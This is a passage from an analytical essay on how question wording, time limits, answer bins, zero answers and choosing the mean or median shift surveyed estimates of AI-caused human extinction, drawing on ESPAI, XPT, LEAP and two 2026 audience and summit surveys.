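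The survey answers go the other way. The survey also asked random groups of the same respondents directly about extinction, without assuming HLMI. Their mean answer to the plainest version of that question was 16.2%, compared with 9% for "extremely bad", though the median was 5% for both. Something other than the assumption must account for the difference between the means, and at least two things could explain it. The direct question counts permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and some respondents may consider disempowerment only "on balance bad". Respondents who have to divide probability among five outcomes may also assign less to the worst one.

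The second explanation fits the tendency of estimates to shift towards equal shares, which are 20% with five outcomes and 50% with a yes-or-no event. But it does not easily explain the 2022 survey, in which the same two questions produced means of 14% and 15.7%. The 2022 gap is uncertain because only 149 people answered the direct question that year. Still, a fixed effect of the wording would not explain why the mean for "extremely bad" fell by five points in a little over a year while the mean for the direct question hardly changed.

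To isolate the effect of assuming HLMI, AI Impacts would have to ask a random half of respondents about the five outcomes without that assumption. Those respondents would also need a sixth option for futures in which HLMI never exists.

### Three direct questions and a 100-year limit

Each respondent saw only one of three versions of the direct question. All three began with "What probability do you put on" and included the phrase "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

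| Version | Cause named | Time limit | People | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In their abstract and plot, Grace and colleagues describe the last column as the share who gave at least 10%, but in one passage they describe it as the share who gave more than 10%. The second description can't be right for the loss-of-control version, because if 51% had answered above 10%, the median would be above 10% too.

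The plain and 100-year versions differ only in the time limit, so comparing them shows its effect. With the limit, the median stays at 5%, the mean falls by 1.8 percentage points, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% falls by six points. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the mean, calculated from the published standard deviations, is about −0.3 to 3.9 points, so chance alone could explain that fall. The interval for the fall in the share is about 1 to 11 points, so the limit probably lowers the answers somewhat.

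If respondents took both versions literally, about 89% of the risk they see (14.4 divided by 16.2) falls within a century, though sampling error alone would allow anything from about 76% to 100%. If the risk were the same for every arrival date and harm followed quickly, the share of risk within a century would equal the share of arrivals within a century, which is slightly over 80% on the pooled HLMI curve and about 50% on the FAOL curve. The extinction answers are therefore compatible with the HLMI dates and hard to reconcile with the FAOL dates, unless late arrival is much safer than early arrival.

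A more mundane possibility is that people who saw no time limit were thinking about the next few decades, so a limit of 100 years would exclude little that they had counted. Asking the question with a 30-year limit would help tell these explanations apart.

Naming a cause changed the answers more than the time limit did, and in the wrong direction. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, since people might also use AI to build weapons, so the loss-of-control version should get lower answers than the plain one. Its mean was 3.2 points higher (confidence interval about 0.9 to 5.5) and its median was twice as high. Its mean was also higher in 2022, at 20.5% compared with 15.7%. Respondents may find a specific story more likely because it is easier to imagine than a general category.

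### How a median can double

In the survey's 2024 round, the median answer to the plain version was 10%, up from 5% the year before, according to Portfolio. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Respondents prefer round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% until it moves straight to 10%. In 2023, 47% of respondents had already answered at least 10%, so only a few more in every hundred had to move from 5% to 10% for the median to double.

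The combined results from all three versions are less alarming. In 2024 the mean was 18.2%, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The same calculation for 2023, weighting each version by its number of respondents, gives a mean of 16.6%, with 47% giving at least 10%. So researchers became a little more worried, assuming the mix of versions stayed about the same. The HLMI date moved five years earlier between these rounds, and perhaps this made some respondents more worried, but we can't tell from the two totals whether the same people changed both answers.

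### Percentages, odds and bins

The largest effect of wording comes from a study of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute reported along with the XPT, in which college graduates estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds and saw the odds of some unlikely events as examples.

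The first answer is 750,000 times the second. By comparison, asking ESPAI's respondents for probabilities instead of years changes their estimated wait for HLMI by a factor of two.

The odds version changed both the scale and the examples, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. On a percentage scale, someone who thinks an event is extremely unlikely may write 1%, because smaller numbers need decimals. Examples of rare events remind people how small a probability can be, but they may also act as anchors and pull answers down too far, so neither version can be treated as neutral.

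Grace and colleagues call this an extreme example but accept that AI researchers might show a similar effect. They expect expertise and quantitative training to weaken it. They also note that respondents who had thought more about AI's social impacts gave higher risk estimates, although those people presumably had more practice with small probabilities.

Their figures for that last point appear inconsistent. In one appendix table, 71% of the people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability above 10%. In another, the median for those who had thought more is 5%, which is impossible if both tables describe the same people. The direct extinction question shows a more modest difference, with a median of 9% among those who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less. In any case, people who worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking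 about it, so these figures don't show that thinking raises the estimate.

A yes-or-no question gives the share of respondents who agree, which can be mistaken for the probability of the event. In 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked 327 computational linguists whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The 36% who agreed may include people who put the chance at 2% and consider that plausible.

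Bins, which let respondents choose a range instead of typing a number, also affect answers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used them to survey the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on the danger of advanced AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after the event.

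Kestin and Soares took the plain version of ESPAI's extinction question and added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". They offered seven bins and used the midpoint of each in their calculations:

| Bin | Counted as |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | 30% |
| 40–60% | 50% |
| 60–80% | 70% |
| 80–95% | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | 97.5% |

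The median rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The medians were calculated from bin midpoints, so they couldn't move by less than a whole bin. Sixty-one percent of the audience stayed in the same bin, 29 people moved up and 6 moved down. The true median could have been anywhere from 40% to 60% before the event and from 60% to 80% after it, so the real change could have been anywhere from a point or two to nearly 40 points.

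Using bin midpoints also limits answers to between 2.5% and 97.5%, so a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million counts as 2.5%. The bins would also have raised ESPAI's median from 5% to 12.5% with no change in anyone's opinion, because a respondent who typed 5% would have had to choose the 5–20% bin, whose midpoint is 12.5%.

The audience's 50% is still far above anything that bins alone could produce from ESPAI's answers. Kestin and Soares think the difference comes partly from more than two years of progress in AI and partly from self-selection, since people chose to attend an event with an alarming title. The added instruction probably raised the answers too. It works like ESPAI's assumption of undisturbed science, but it sets the chance of effective regulation close to zero. Because all of these things changed at once, we can't say how much of the difference is due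 to the instruction.

### Answers of exactly zero

XPT participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues quote the medians, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Group | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

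The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', but it is very uncertain, with the top of its interval twenty times the bottom. The general existential-risk group had only 15 members. These figures cover only extinction, so they should be lower than ESPAI's, which also include disempowerment.

Seven participants gave a probability of exactly zero. Without them, the answers of the superforecasters and domain experts run from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Leaving out the zeros affects the 5th percentile much more than the 95th. If all 88 superforecasters and 59 domain experts answered, the 5th percentile of the remaining answers is between the 9th and 10th percentiles of the whole group, and the median is at about the 52nd.

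An answer of 0% to a risk question is like an answer of "never" to a date question, in that analysts must decide whether to drop, replace or keep it. But extreme answers can shift a mean of probabilities much less than a mean of dates, because probabilities must lie between 0% and 100%. Among the 1,321 people who answered ESPAI's plain version, changing one answer from 0% to 100% would raise the mean by less than 0.1 percentage points.

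The next table applies different floors to seven invented answers: 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 80%.

| Floor | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 17.3% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 17.3% |
| 1% | 5% | 17.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 22.1% |

A probability floor changes the median only if the floor is higher than the median, just as a date cap changes a median date only if the cap is earlier. A floor can raise the mean by at most its own value. A 1% floor would therefore raise ESPAI's mean of 16.2% to at most 17.2%, and the increase would be smaller in practice because many people gave more than 1%.

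A ceiling can change the mean much more. In the example, lowering the 80% answer to 25% cuts the mean from 17.3% to 9.4%. ESPAI's mean is likewise more than three times its median because a minority of very worried respondents accounts for much of the mean. The people who answered zero have little influence on it, so the choice between reporting the mean and the median matters more than how the zeros are handled.

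In the study of college graduates, though, a floor would hide the main result. A floor of 1% would raise the odds group's median from 1 in 15 million to 1%, shrinking the gap between the medians from a factor of 750,000 to a factor of five.

### Slow and rapid progress

ESPAI's risk questions don't ask how the danger depends on when advanced AI arrives. The ninth wave of LEAP comes closer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They answered once assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The median experts' answers were:

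| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes a catastrophe this century five times as likely. This supports the view that early arrival is more dangerous, but the factor of five overstates the difference. If progress is slow until 2030, the most advanced AI may not arrive this century, which also lowers the 2% risk in that scenario. Suppose it had a 70% chance of arriving by 2100 in the slow scenario, and only such systems could cause the catastrophe. The risk given late arrival would then be 2% divided by 0.7, or about 2.9%, and early arrival would be about 3.5 times as dangerous.

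In both scenarios in the table, half of the risk before 2100 comes after 2050, so an estimate with a 2050 deadline would miss half of it. ESPAI's 100-year limit removed only about a tenth. In the rapid scenario, AI would match or surpass the best people by 2030, so the risk after 2050 can't be due to AI arriving late. The experts must expect the danger to last for decades, or the harm to come long after the systems do.

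We can estimate the overall risk by weighting the risk in each scenario by the shares LEAP published in its first wave: 28% for slow, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between 4% and 8%. However, the 23% was a forecast of votes, and the experts' real probability of rapid progress might have been only 12%. Moving the other 11 points to the slow scenario would lower the overall risk by about 0.9 percentage points. This calculation mixes averages and medians from different waves, so it gives only the rough size of the correction.

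The severity of the event in the question affects the estimates far more than that. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, which is higher than the experts' figure, although in the XPT they thought extinction much less likely than the AI experts did.

### Fifty-nine safety leaders

In a survey taken in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security (a meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk), attendees estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They also gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The published results cover the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers.

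| | Median | Mean | Middle half | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14% to 50% | 5% to 95% |
| Year of a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2034 | 2031 to 2036 | 2027 to 2045 |

The correlation between the two answers was −0.25, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk. If the dates roughly follow a bell curve, a date five years later corresponds to a risk estimate about eight points lower, which is a little steeper than McAleese's guess of one point per year of delay. But the relationship is weak. Differences in dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, and with 59 people the 95% confidence interval for the correlation just includes zero.

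A correlation across respondents between arrival dates and risk also doesn't show how one person's risk estimate would change with the arrival year. Someone may give both an early date and a high risk because she expects rapid progress or is generally alarmed about AI, but she might not think that a delay would reduce the risk at all.

The sample is heavily selected. People who consider AI harmless or think AGI is a century away rarely become leaders in preventing AI catastrophes. The middle half of these respondents' dates spans five years, while in AI Impacts' merged analysis of the 2023 ESPAI answers it runs from about 2045 to after 2120. A critic of the summit survey objected that the organizers had invited mainly people from one cluster of opinion within the field, then asked them to read essays by its central figures. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before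 reading the essays, or had thought about the questions long before.

Selection may have weakened the correlation as well as raised the average risk estimate. People who give late dates probably attend only if they consider AI very dangerous, so the sample lacks people with late dates and low risk estimates, who would have strengthened the correlation.

Respondents also interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they did not consider necessarily bad. Another did not count a future in which humanity deliberately hands power to a successor that keeps many of its values. A single figure of 25% combines answers based on these different readings.

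### How large the effect of capping is by comparison

None of these surveys reports how its risk estimate would change if late dates were treated differently. A cap at 2100 would change nothing in the summit survey, because the latest date anyone gave was 2045. The XPT and the 100-year version of ESPAI's question both state a deadline, so in principle their respondents have already allowed for late arrival.

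ESPAI's "extremely bad" question is the best one to recalculate. If its 9% mean applies to every arrival date, arrivals by 2100 contribute 6.8% on the HLMI curve and about 4% on the FAOL curve. A cap at 2100 raises both to 9%. An analyst could use the published answers to do this for each respondent, multiplying their risk by their own chance of arrival by 2100. This would account for any tendency of people who expect earlier arrival to give higher risks, but it would still assume that each person's risk is the same for every date.

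| Change | Estimates compared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Capping the HLMI curve at 2100 | 6.8% and 9% | 1.3 |
| Capping the FAOL curve at 2100 | 4% and 9% | 2.2 |
| Removing the 100-year limit | 14.4% and 16.2% | 1.1 |
| Naming loss of control as the cause | 16.2% and 19.4% | 1.2 |
| Asking directly instead of listing five outcomes | 9% and 16.2% | 1.8 |
| Reporting the mean instead of the median (plain version) | 5% and 16.2% | 3.2 |
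| Assuming rapid instead of slow progress (LEAP) | 2% and 10% | 5 |
| Asking AI experts instead of superforecasters (XPT) | 0.38% and 3% | 8 |
| Asking for a percentage instead of odds with examples | 1 in 15 million and 5% | 750,000 |

Capping changes the HLMI estimate about as much as a small change of wording does, and much less than the choice between the mean and the median. It more than doubles the estimate for FAOL, where more than half of the probability lies beyond 2100. The first two ratios follow from arithmetic and an assumption of constant risk. The last is less reliable because it comes from people who probably had no settled estimate, and nobody has shown that AI researchers would react the same way.

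An analyst can calculate how much a cap added, but not what odds a person who gave a percentage would have given. Learning how much ESPAI's 5% depends on the percentage format would require asking a random half of the next round's respondents for odds.
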